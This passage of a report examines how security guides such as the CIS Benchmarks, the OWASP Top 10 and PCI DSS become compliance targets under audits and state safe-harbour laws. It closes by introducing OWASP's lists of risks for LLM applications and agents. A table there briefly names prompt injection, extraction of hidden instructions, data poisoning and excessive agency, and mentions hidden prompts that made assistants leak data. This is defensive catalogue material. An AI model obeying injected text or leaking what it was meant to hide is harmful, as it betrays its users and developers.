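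Guides also come into use through training, though more loosely. A list of ten risks is a ready-made syllabus, and SANS built courses on the CIS Controls. The employer usually has to pay and the developer has to attend, but nobody has to change a system afterwards, so training probably spreads a guide's vocabulary more than the use of its measures.

### What the payment-card standard requires

The strongest commercial pressure comes from the card companies. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa released the first Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004 and formed a council to manage it. Shops that want to take cards have little choice but to comply. According to IBM's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard 4.0.1 (PCI DSS 4.0.1)*, merchants and their service providers must report on their compliance every year, and an outside assessor may examine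 them and issue an attestation.

The current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) requires a business to write configuration standards for all its system components (Requirement 2.2.1). These must address all known vulnerabilities and be consistent with "industry-accepted system hardening standards or vendor hardening recommendations". The business must keep them up to date and apply them to each new system before, or immediately after, connecting it to live operations. The assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, and checks the settings on the machines.

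The requirement doesn't mention CIS, but a separate guidance column lists it as a source of advice, along with ISO, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and product vendors. A business can therefore pass without using a CIS Benchmark, for example by following Microsoft's advice for Windows. It cannot invent its own rules, though. The council lets businesses meet many requirements by a method of their own if they achieve a stated objective, but the objective for 2.2.1 also refers to industry-accepted standards or vendor recommendations.

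This wording gets firmer as other companies turn it into instructions. *Define and enforce secure configuration standards (hardening)*, part of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide for customers who handle card data, first mentions the CIS Benchmarks as one of several examples of a recognised standard. Its practical steps then begin with "Adopt CIS Benchmarks" and go on to enforce them with an AWS product. The advice is sensible, since a customer who uses a well-known guide will rarely have to argue with an assessor about whether the industry accepts it. But a customer who reads only Amazon's page could easily believe that the card companies require CIS.

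The council did write some rules itself, such as requirement 2.2.2 on default accounts. If a business uses a default account, it must change the password; otherwise it must remove or disable the account. The assessor watches an administrator try to log in with the default accounts. Default passwords are much the same problem on every product, so one rule is enough. Detailed settings differ from product to product, so the council refers to outside guides instead of writing and updating more than a hundred of its own.

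### California's minimum

Guides can also help define what a law means by "reasonable" security. A California law of 2004 requires businesses to protect personal information with reasonable security practices but doesn't list them. In a February 2016 report on data breaches, the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, called the twenty CIS Controls of the time a minimum for every organisation that collects or maintains personal information. She added that failing to implement all the Controls that apply to an organisation's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

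Law firms saw at once that the statement was more than advice. Cooley's *California Attorney General's 2016 Data Breach Report* (2016) noted that a "recommendation" had taken the form of a directive, and Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* described "a striking effort to regulate-by-report". An attorney general can sue a business, but a judge decides what is reasonable, so the statement was a warning about enforcement and did not change the law.

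How much it demanded depends on the words "that apply". A firm with no wireless network could skip the control on wireless access, but it is much less clear whether a firm could skip a control because it was too expensive. The headline of the press release, PR Newswire's *California Attorney General Concludes that Failing to Implement the Center for Internet* (2016), omitted the qualification.

JD Supra's *Cyber Security Impossible* made the sharpest criticism, that Harris had treated "an aspirational ceiling" as a minimum. The twenty Controls contained more than 100 sub-controls, and many organisations could not implement them all. That objection was fair in 2016, when CIS did not yet sort its measures by size of organisation. It would be weaker against the 56 safeguards of Implementation Group 1, which Texas legislators later used for mid-sized firms.

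### Safe harbours in Ohio and other states

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, rewards organisations that follow a named guide by giving them some protection from liability, an arrangement called a safe harbour. As quoted in TrustedSec's *Is Ohio Senate Bill 220 an Example for the Other 49 States*, the act is an incentive to voluntary action and does not create a minimum standard. This is close to the opposite of the Californian approach, although both rely on the CIS Controls.

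Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The programme's scale depends on the company's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. The Code's *Reasonable conformance* lists the frameworks, which include three sets of NIST documents, the US government's rules for cloud services, the ISO 27000 family and the CIS Controls. A company may combine them.

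A company that meets these conditions gets an affirmative defence, which it has to raise and prove itself. The defence applies to tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a data breach on poor security. Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure* (2018) notes that it doesn't apply to contract or statutory claims, so a company that promised its customers good security can still be sued for breaking that promise.

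The defence may add less than it seems to. In an ordinary negligence case the plaintiff has to show that the company was careless, and a company that follows a respected framework can already argue that it wasn't. Ohio's act specifies which frameworks count, but a company that relies on it must prove that it conformed. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects this to be hard because some of the frameworks, such as NIST's, have no standard certification process. A scanner can check a Benchmark's rules, but the act lists the CIS Controls, many of whose safeguards concern inventories and procedures that a person has to assess.

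Other states copied the idea and changed the terms. The table compares four of the laws.

| State | What a qualifying company gets | Main limits | Time to adopt a revised framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | An affirmative defence to tort claims over a data breach | Contract and statutory claims remain | One year |
| Utah (2021) | Much the same defence | Not available in some cases where the company had notice of the threat that led to the breach | One year |
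| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages in tort claims | Not available after gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct | Six months |
| Texas (2025) | No exemplary (punitive) damages | Only for firms with fewer than 250 employees; ordinary compensation remains | One year, or the framework's own start date if later |

Connecticut's protection looks particularly weak. It has an exception for gross negligence and wilful conduct, which the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) lists as one of three ways the law differs from its models. Courts award punitive damages mostly for such conduct, so the exception may remove much of the law's protection. Oklahoma, Iowa and Tennessee have also passed versions, which Troutman Pepper's *More Safe Harbor Protections for Navigating Cyber and Privacy Litigation* describes as clearly inspired by the earlier laws.

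Texas refers to consensus guides most precisely. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) divides small businesses into three groups by size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs simplified measures, including password policies and staff training. A firm with 20 to 99 needs "moderate requirements", including those of Implementation Group 1 of the CIS Controls. A firm with 100 to 249 must conform to a full framework from a list like Ohio's with several additions, and to the payment-card standard if it applies.

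The drafting is less clear than this sounds. A separate condition requires every programme, at firms of any size, to conform to a recognised framework. Read literally, a ten-person firm would need a complete framework as well as the simplified measures, which legislators can hardly have meant. For the middle group, the word "including" suggests that the 56 safeguards may not be enough on their own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* argues that the law's narrowness and ambiguity "do little to change the risk calculus". Shook is a law firm writing for businesses, which would like broader immunity, but its point is a good one, because Texas generally reserves exemplary damages for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a business that had really carried out 56 safeguards would seldom face them.

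All four of these states tie their protection to the latest version of a framework, so legislators do not have to rewrite the law whenever technology changes. When CIS revises the Controls, it therefore changes a condition of legal protection in several states without a vote in any of them. CIS consults widely, but it is a private body that sells products based on the list, and this arrangement gives it more influence over the law than its volunteers probably had in mind.

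Ohio has gone further with its own local governments. A 2025 law requires counties, municipalities and townships to start adopting measures based on the CIS Controls and the NIST framework, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Controls Central to Ohio's New Cybersecurity Law for Political Subdivisions* (2025). CIS has an obvious interest in calling its Controls central, but the law does impose an obligation rather than offer an incentive.

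### Whether courts have tested the safe harbours

Ohio's law has been in force for almost eight years, and no court seems to have decided whether a company met its conditions, though such rulings are easy to miss. Counsel Stack's legal database entry on the section, *Safe harbor requirements* (2026), lists two related cases, both from 2025.

In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), people who had given the state lottery their personal details sued in the Ohio Court of Claims after a breach in December 2023. They argued that because the state's safe harbour act protects companies with reasonable security, the lottery must have had a duty to provide it. The judge rejected this because the act states that it creates no right to sue. He dismissed the whole case, so the lottery never needed the safe harbour defence. The ruling confirms that, in Ohio, a company's failure to follow a listed framework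 gives a plaintiff no claim under the act. A business that adopts the CIS Controls but leaves gaps therefore can't be sued under the act for those gaps.

The other case concerns CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services, whose clients' employees sued over stolen data. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal court in Ohio dismissed several claims in June 2025 but let the negligence claim continue. The defence covers negligence claims, but a ruling this early reveals little about it, whether or not CBIZ meant to use it. At that stage a court presumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and whether a company conformed to a framework is a question of fact.

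This timing matters because a 2018 note for Ohio's legislature, quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, predicted that the act would discourage some plaintiffs and help courts dispose of cases more promptly. A defence that depends on evidence is unlikely to end many cases at the start, so companies would still pay for much of the litigation. The act may deter some suits, but this is hard to measure because unfiled suits leave no record. The Akron Legal News also noted that the act doesn't specify what the defence does at trial. An affirmative defence normally defeats the claim, so this worry may be exaggerated, but only a ruling can settle it.

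Texas's law has been in force only since September 2025, so a lawsuit over a breach since then is unlikely to have reached trial.

### How many people use the guides

Claims about how widely a guide is used often mix four measures: downloads and membership, awareness, inclusion in tools, and settings verified on real machines. A guide can do well on the first three even when few machines have been verified to use its settings.

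CIS's figure of 12,000 community members is its own count, and a large number helps it sell memberships. The figure covers people who signed up to help write the Benchmarks, not the organisations that apply them. Downloads would be little better as a measure of use. An administrator may download a guide and never apply it, or apply one copy to 10,000 computers, and a customer who buys a ready-hardened image doesn't need a copy.

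Awareness is just as hard to measure. A survey could establish how many developers have heard of the OWASP Top 10, but developers who recognise the name may not know the contents. In the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, several professional developers didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, although weak cryptography is a regular topic on the list.

A guide's inclusion in security tools is the easiest kind of use to confirm, because anyone can look at what Tenable, Amazon or Canonical offers. It shows that vendors expect customers to want checks based on the guide, but not how many customers run them or what they do about the failures.

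The German study by Stöckle and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on verified settings. It measured compliance of 12% and 35% in two municipalities, and even these figures may overstate the guide's effect, because Windows 10 meets about 18% of the CIS rules as installed. If the municipalities' guide had a similar starting point, the municipality at 35% had carried out only about a fifth of the remaining rules (17 of 82 percentage points), and the other had made no measurable progress. Any larger survey should report the default score beside the measured one.

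Certificate counts are also verified figures, though the check is looser where certificates rest on self-assessment. After ten years of government promotion, there were only about 0.6% as many Cyber Essentials certificates as eligible organisations.

### What made them spread

Successful guides are short, free, specific, easy for a machine to check, or demanded by a third party, but few are all of these. The OWASP Top 10 is short and free, but a scanner can test for only part of it. Some CIS Benchmarks exceed 1,000 pages, though their length hardly matters when software reads them. ISO charges for its standards, yet laws in Ohio and Texas cite them alongside the free CIS Controls.

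Outside demand seems to matter most in whether organisations use a guide. The two German municipalities had a specific guide, but fear of breaking things stopped them from applying it. Cyber Essentials is short, cheap and specific, yet most eligible organisations have no customer who insists on it. Businesses that take card payments, by contrast, are required to follow a security standard. These comparisons are rough because the cases differ in many other ways, but they all support the same conclusion.

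The other qualities help mainly by making a guide easy to require. A buyer, assessor or legislator needs an existing document that is easy to cite and makes it clear whether somebody followed it. CIS meets this need because a computer either passes or fails most Benchmark rules, and its Implementation Groups gave Texas a ready-made tier for mid-sized firms. Drafters who want a guide to spread should therefore work out early who might require it and what evidence they would accept. However, people who follow a guide to satisfy an auditor may do only what the auditor checks.

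## How to tell when a guide has become a compliance target

Auditors need rules that a client can pass or fail, and they often take them from guides written for other purposes. A guide has become a compliance target when people follow it to pass an audit, win a contract or limit their liability. It may still do a lot of good, but a high score on it means less than it did when nobody had a reason to seek one.

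### OWASP's warning about its own list

In *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard*, OWASP describes the list as primarily an awareness document, but notes that organisations have used it as the industry's de facto standard since 2003. OWASP is partly responsible for this because, according to NVISO, the list began as a set of "vulnerabilities that require immediate remediation", which security professionals were supposed to include in their reviews. The categories have since become so broad that half of them cover more than 30 weakness types each, and OWASP no longer claims that anyone can test against the list.

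OWASP's page, which still refers to the 2021 edition, compares the Top 10 with the ASVS for eleven uses. Grouped by verdict, they look like this:

| Use | Top 10 | ASVS |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Yes | – |
| Training | Entry level | Comprehensive |
| Coding standard, secure code review, peer review checklist, penetration testing, tool support | Bare minimum | Yes |
| Design and architecture, unit testing, integration testing, secure supply chain | Occasionally | Yes |

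OWASP recommends the Top 10 without qualification only for raising awareness. A customer whose contract asks for a penetration test "against the OWASP Top 10" is asking for what OWASP considers the bare minimum.

Some entries also describe flaws that no tool can detect. Insecure Design, sixth on the current list, is the clearest example. Suppose a shop gives every new customer a £10 voucher but forgets to limit how many accounts one person can open. A thief opens a thousand accounts and collects £10,000. Every line of the program does what its author intended, so a scanner that looks for known coding mistakes finds nothing. Somebody has to ask what the shop wanted to happen and how a dishonest customer might exploit the offer.

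Logging is hard to test. A tool that reads source code can detect that a program keeps no logs, but often cannot determine whether the logs include the events that matter. A penetration tester can attack a test environment, but the company rarely watches that environment the way it watches its live systems. OWASP thinks the only real test is to interview the staff and ask for a sample of incidents they handled well.

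OWASP therefore tells tool vendors to use the ASVS instead, and discourages any claim of full coverage of the Top 10 because "it's simply untrue". A vendor can easily make that claim in good faith. The Insecure Design category contains 39 weakness types, and a vendor whose product detects one or two of them can mark the category as covered. Invicti, which sells a web scanner, is more careful, and its *OWASP Top 10* concedes that a few categories cannot be tested directly at all. UltraViolet Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 2025 and what it means for modern AppSec programs*, however, tells readers that the list's priorities are "now effectively required by this updated standard", although OWASP has no power to require anything.

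### How a score comes apart from security

A buyer or regulator cannot see how secure an organisation is, so it relies on a visible measure, such as the share of rules that a computer passes. This share is a reasonable proxy while nothing depends on it, because organisations that are careful about security tend to pass more rules. Once a contract or a fine depends on it, staff have a reason to raise it with as little effort as possible. The easiest rules to pass are rarely the most important, so when staff focus on them, the score rises faster than security does. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

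An invented example shows how large the gap can get. A firm's server has to follow a guide with 100 rules. If the firm followed none of them, it could expect to lose 100 units of money a year to attacks. One rule, which closes a remote login page to the open internet, would prevent 46 units of that loss. Nine others would each prevent 5 units, and the remaining 90 would each prevent 0.1.

The firm passes 70 rules. It fails the remote login rule, four of the nine important rules and 25 minor ones, so its expected loss is 46 + 20 + 2.5 = 68.5 units. The auditor's pass mark is 95%.

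| | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 70% | 68.5 |
| After fixing the 25 minor rules | 95% | 66 |
| After fixing only the remote login | 71% | 22.5 |

An administrator can apply all the minor rules in just over four hours, at ten minutes each, without breaking anything. Closing the login page is harder because a supplier uses it for maintenance and would need another way in. The administrator applies only the minor rules, and the firm passes its audit, but its expected loss falls by less than 4%. Closing the login page instead would have cut the expected loss by two thirds but left the firm 24 points short of the pass mark.

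The problem in this example arises without anyone cheating or lying to the auditor, because the score counts every rule equally. Weighting the rules by how much they protect would fix it, but CIS Benchmarks have no field for that information, and for most rules nobody has measured it. As a cruder fix without weights, the auditor can name a few rules that every client must pass regardless of its total score, and can list the failed rules beside the percentage.

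### What perfect compliance leaves open

In the example, the firm chose badly among good rules. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined the rules themselves, asking what could still go wrong in an organisation that follows every rule to the letter and does nothing else. It audited three American standards: the tax agency's rules for protecting federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075), the 2016 edition of the payment-card standard PCI DSS, and one of the security standards for the electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6).

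Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, each read the tax rules line by line and logged every passage that could lead to problems. Smaller groups then did the same for the other two standards. The researchers dropped findings they could not all agree on and rated the rest by the likelihood and severity of the problem. They then asked four compliance experts to judge 49 of the findings. An expert "confirmed" a finding if they had seen the problem or its consequences firsthand, and called it "plausible" if it could happen elsewhere.

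| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Problems per 100 controls | High or extremely high risk | Experts' verdicts on a selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 26 | 15 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 5 | 8 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 27 | 5 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |
| All three | 1,239 | 148 | 12 | 28 | 36 confirmed, 10 plausible, 3 rejected |

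The grid standard has at least as many problems per control as the tax rules and about five times as many as the payment-card standard. Stevens and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, and it has the fewest problems in total, but it is also by far the shortest.

About half of the 148 problems were processes with a step missing. For example, PCI DSS required firms to deal with weaknesses found in penetration tests, without specifying who should do it or by when. Many rules were in the passive voice, which left it unclear who had to act. Other rules counted the wrong thing. The tax agency told organisations to check every third piece of discarded storage media to confirm the data was gone, so a small memory stick counted as much as a disk holding a whole archive. The grid standard let some equipment keep its factory password if the vendor had generated a different one for each device,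 but an attacker who worked out the vendor's method could predict those passwords.

The researchers gave the experts mostly high-risk findings to check, so we can infer little about the other 99 from the 36 they confirmed out of 49. One person each judged the card and grid standards. The grid expert had helped write the grid standards and found it hard to ignore the protection that neighbouring documents provide. He had a point, because the researchers audited each document as if it stood alone. Like most of the standards, the audit rests on the agreement of experienced people, but Stevens and colleagues published every finding, so readers can dispute them one at a time.

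NIST insists that nobody should use its guidelines as audit checklists, yet all four experts in the study had seen auditors go through such documents line by line. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data inspection. A payment-card assessor said that firms typically put one or two people on repairs full-time for the 30 to 40 days before he arrives. Power companies often spend a year preparing for an inspection that happens every three years. People do fix real weaknesses in these bursts, but the organisation is then safest on the day of the inspection, while attacks can come at any time.

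The rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Two sections of PCI DSS added checks only for firms that already had a certain control, so a firm was less likely to fail if it didn't have the control. The grid regulator could fine a company up to $1 million a day, even for a weakness it had found and reported itself. The grid expert thought this led companies to do the minimum and keep quiet.

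None of this shows how often compliant organisations suffer breaches. Stevens and colleagues mention the retailer Target, which auditors certified in September 2013, two months before a huge data theft, but one case shows only that certified organisations can still be breached. The best figures on how often this happens are still the insurance claims of firms certified under Cyber Essentials, which suggest that compliance helps. The two results are compatible, because a standard can leave dozens of gaps and still be much better than nothing.

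Insurers could use the same claims data to find out how much firms improve their security just for the assessment. If firms let it lapse afterward, claims should become more frequent as a certificate ages; otherwise the rate should stay flat. Certificates start on different dates, so seasonal changes in claims would not distort the comparison much.

### Forced password changes

Some rules do harm even when everyone follows them sincerely, and audits can keep such rules in place for years. The best-documented case is requiring people to change their passwords every month or quarter.

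The rule requiring regular password changes made sense when it was new. An attacker who stole a file of scrambled passwords needed months of computing to recover them, by which time users would have changed them. Regular changes also eventually shut out anyone who had secretly learned a password. Faster computers removed most of the first benefit. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) treats the rule as one of several that arose from past concerns and have been challenged by later research.

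*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large study of the other benefit. It used the successive passwords of more than 7,700 accounts. People who must change a password tend to alter the old one slightly, for example from "Sunflower1" to "Sunflower2". The researchers wrote a program that tries the most likely alterations of an old password first, and measured how soon it reached the new one.

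An attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords could recover the new password within seconds for 41% of the accounts. An attacker who could only guess at the login page needed about five guesses for 17% of them. Expiry therefore stopped most attackers who were limited to the login page, but only after a delay. If passwords expire every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, which is usually long enough. The researchers concluded that their study "calls into question the merit" of continuing password expiry, and other work has found that frequent changes lead people to write their passwords down near their desks.

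Practitioners noticed the study quickly, but institutions took longer. Schneier (2010), in *Changing Passwords*, linked to the study and told readers that choosing a good password for the sites that matter is far more important than changing it. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, the chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues in 2016 why the agency was recommending frequent changes to the public. They told her it must be good advice, because the agency's own staff had to change their passwords every 60 days. The agency's information chiefs asked her for research, and the most relevant study she had was the one from 2010.

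NIST reversed its position in 2017, when it said in its new digital identity guidelines that organisations should not make people change passwords at regular intervals, but must require a change if there is evidence of compromise. The 2025 revision, published fifteen years after the study, strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

Audited standards were even slower to change. When Stevens and colleagues examined the IRS's rules in 2017 and 2018, the current edition, from 2016, still required regular password changes. The IRS had copied this requirement from an old version of NIST's general catalogue of controls, which NIST had since revised twice. An office that followed NIST's latest advice would have broken the IRS rule. The researchers thought the IRS was forcing organisations into a worse decision than they might have made without it.

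Other guides have loosened their password-expiry rules without dropping them. The 2024 edition of PCI DSS still has a 90-day limit, but only for accounts protected by a password alone, and a business can avoid it by continuously assessing how secure each account is. The CIS Benchmark for Windows 10 used to set a maximum password age of 60 days, and the one for Windows 11 allows 365. The PCI DSS rule is defensible, since expiry helps more when an account has no second proof of identity. A yearly change is harder to justify, because it still inconveniences users and gives a thief an average of six months to use a stolen password.

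A rule like this is hard to drop because, as Herley argued, no event ever proves a security measure unnecessary. An administrator who drops the rule and then suffers a break-in will have to explain the decision, while one who keeps it will not. The rule is also easy to audit, since the maximum password age is a single number on a settings page, and auditors tend to like such rules whether or not they work.

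### The surgical checklist that worked until it was compulsory

Medicine has a larger and more carefully measured example of a voluntary list becoming an official requirement. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist prompts the team to confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the equipment, and to count the instruments afterwards. A 2009 study of eight hospitals found that after they adopted it, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Britain started a national programme within weeks.

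Ontario's health ministry then ordered hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The comparison was adjusted for patients' age, health and type of surgery.

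| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Emergency department visits within 30 days | 10.44% | 10.55% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. A separate analysis of children's operations in Ontario found no improvement in complications either.

A finding of no significant fall in deaths is weaker than a finding of no fall, though. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. That rules out a fall as large as the near-halving of 2009, but the data are consistent with both no effect and a true reduction of a fifth. A reduction of that size would mean about 150 fewer deaths in three months across these hospitals, an excellent result for a one-page list.

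Several explanations compete for the gap between the two studies, and they have different lessons for people who write security guides.

One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the work. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and after June 2010 the provincial figure never fell below 98%. In an editorial accompanying the study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health mainly doubted these self-reported figures (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, 2014). In a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall for the others. But Urbach and colleagues think that selection explains much of this difference, presumably because teams skip the paperwork when a patient is dying. Incomplete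 use can't be the full explanation, since Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the 2009 hospitals made their gains without completing every item.

The list itself may not have caused the improvements. Most of the other studies that found large effects combined it with extensive team training or a much broader safety system, and the benefit may have come from nurses and surgeons learning to speak up. The Ontario ministry did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told the researchers they had used some special intervention or educational programme, so the difference may lie in how good the training was.

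Making the surgical checklist compulsory may itself have made it less effective. Newsday's *Safety checklists for surgery may not lower deaths, complications* also raises this possibility. Urbach and colleagues could test it only indirectly. They reasoned that hospitals that adopted the checklist early were probably keener on it, and found that these hospitals did no better than late adopters. This is some evidence against the idea that enthusiasm makes the checklist work better, though every hospital knew by then that public reporting was coming.

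The early results may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. The 2009 study compared hospitals with their own past and had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know somebody is watching. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results. In 2014 no randomised trial had shown that the checklist works, although a later trial in two Norwegian hospitals found fewer complications. Ontario also had less room to improve. Its initial death rate was half that of the hospitals in the 2009 study, and about 60% of its operations were on patients who went home without being admitted.

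The last two explanations seem to best account for the size of the gap, because they would have shrunk the effect even if every Ontario team had used the checklist perfectly. The reporting figures are still a good example of a failed proxy. When almost every large hospital reports 99% or 100%, patients can't use the number to choose between them, and the ministry can't use it to decide where to send help.

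### Signs to look for

Someone without breach data can still check for several signs that a guide has become a compliance target. Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it is worth looking for more than one.

| Where to look | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Nearly everybody scores close to 100%, or just above the pass mark, while results elsewhere don't improve | The rules are easy and people really do follow them |
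| Dates of repairs | Most changes to the systems fall in the weeks before an audit | Planned maintenance happens at that time of year |
| Rules that stay failed | The same difficult rules fail every year, and managers renew the exceptions | Nobody can replace the old equipment yet, and other protection surrounds it |
| Staff's reasons | People explain a measure by saying that the auditor wants it | The person who knows the reason works elsewhere |
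| Age of the rules | The guide keeps a rule that its own source has dropped | The drafters have newer evidence |
| Bad news | An organisation that reports its own weakness fares worse than one that never looked | The weakness was old and the organisation had hidden it |
| Sales material | A vendor promises full coverage of a list that has untestable entries | The vendor's staff also do the interviews and design reviews |

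The cheapest direct test is an unannounced scan. An auditor scans the same computers with the same tool on a random date and subtracts the result from the official score. A difference of a few points is normal because systems change all the time, but a difference of thirty points means the official score is accurate only for the week of the audit.

A scan on a random date would not have caught the problem at the firm in the worked example, because its 95% score was genuine all year. Catching it takes a test that doesn't depend on the guide. The firm could hire testers to break in without telling them the rules. If they get in through a gap that the guide covers but the firm left open, the firm got a priority wrong that its score didn't reveal. If they get in through something the guide doesn't mention, the guide needs a new rule.

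Legal and commercial rewards are also worth checking because they show where the pressure to conform comes from. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes Ohio's safe harbour as relying primarily on NIST's standards. The safe harbour protects a company that conforms but gives it nothing extra for doing more.

### Why audited minimums are still worth having

Critics of compliance usually compare an audited organisation with one that thinks carefully about its own risks, but many organisations would not think that carefully without audits. The two German municipalities had a good guide but no effective pressure to follow it. The grid expert in Stevens and colleagues' study had audited some power facilities that went well beyond the standard and others whose entire security programme was what the standard required.

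The worked example supports the same defence. Suppose another firm starts with none of the 100 rules in place and stops at 95%, skipping the remote login rule and four of the important rules because they are the most trouble. This firm has gamed the audit as thoroughly as the other one, but its expected loss still falls by about a third, from 100 units to 66. The audit did little for the firm that started at 70% because that firm had already done most of the useful easy work.

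Practitioners often describe frameworks as a starting point. In *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity?* (Lynch, 2018), Dan Medina of the security company Glasswall Solutions calls NIST's standards a "really great step to get you where you want to be", and adds that anyone still working from the checklists should be well past that. Better organisations do seem to go beyond the minimum. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studies organisations that add their own measures to fill the gaps they see in compulsory programmes. New York City's staff, for example, send every system change request to a review board, which closes several of the gaps that the earlier audit found in the tax rules.

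Audits do the most harm when they stop a good organisation from doing something better, as the password rule did. So the argument for audited minimums is strongest when the list is short, when an organisation can substitute a better measure and explain why, and when there is a way to remove bad rules. Stevens and colleagues suggest that regulators should also be more lenient with organisations that report their own weaknesses. They also suggest a third verdict, between pass and fail, for old equipment that is plainly insecure but that nobody can yet replace. The grid standard let such equipment count as compliant, which hides the risk from the people who run it.

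Getting a bad rule removed was hard. None of the three standards had a channel for reporting unsafe rules. The researchers tried the tax agency nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. MITRE told them that compliance documents were outside its remit. The payment-card council was more receptive. Its working group said it had already adopted one of their recommendations for the next edition, but the researchers had needed a member organisation to pass on their findings. Any body that writes a guide could do better by publishing an address for complaints and promising to answer them by a fixed date.

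## How consensus lists for AI applications are made

OWASP now also writes awareness lists for software built on AI. Its drafters have had to rank risks while the products were still changing, with much less data than the team that writes its web list had, and with sponsors who sell products to address those risks. People drafting AI safety guidance will probably start with similar problems.

### The current documents

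The best-known consensus list for AI applications is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. It covers programs, such as customer service assistants, that contain a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the first edition dates from 2023, and the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two new categories. OWASP (2026) published the third edition on 3 August 2026. It kept all ten categories, but renamed one and changed the positions of eight.

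| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or library from somebody else is faulty or sabotaged |
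| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the model or the data it learns from |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests run up huge computing bills or slow the service for everyone |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but convincing output leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | A user extracts instructions or other material that the developer meant to hide |
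| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The document store that the model searches for answers has flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it |

In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks by calling tools and remembering earlier steps. OWASP credits more than 100 experts with the list, while its launch post (OWASP, 2025) puts the number in the hundreds and describes the entries as responses to real incidents, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. The LLM list is for applications that have a model as one component, and the agentic list covers models that act by themselves. The Excessive Agency entry in the LLM list also concerns models that act by themselves, so the developer of even a simple agent needs both lists.

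The OWASP AI Exchange is closer to a control catalogue, which OWASP advertises as 384 pages of free guidance on threats to AI systems and measures against them. Rob van der Veer, the chief AI officer of Software Improvement Group, started it in 2022, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. OWASP counts 83 contributors from 25 countries. Anyone can ask questions in public, but people have to apply to join the authors' discussion channel.

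The SANS Institute lists CIS, OWASP, NIST and itself among the founding participants in MOSAIC, a forum for coordinating AI security guidance. Van der Veer said that the forum's job was "not to build another framework". That is a sensible aim, since OWASP alone added a maturity framework for agents in June 2026 and an Agent Control Standard in September. CIS once complained of a "fog of more" in security advice, and AI security seems to have reached the same state in about three years. A forum can align the vocabulary, but it gives participants little reason to withdraw their own documents.

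### How OWASP chose the 2026 order

OWASP ranked the earlier editions of the LLM list by consensus alone, with hundreds of practitioners voting on which risks mattered most. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at first and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the decision.

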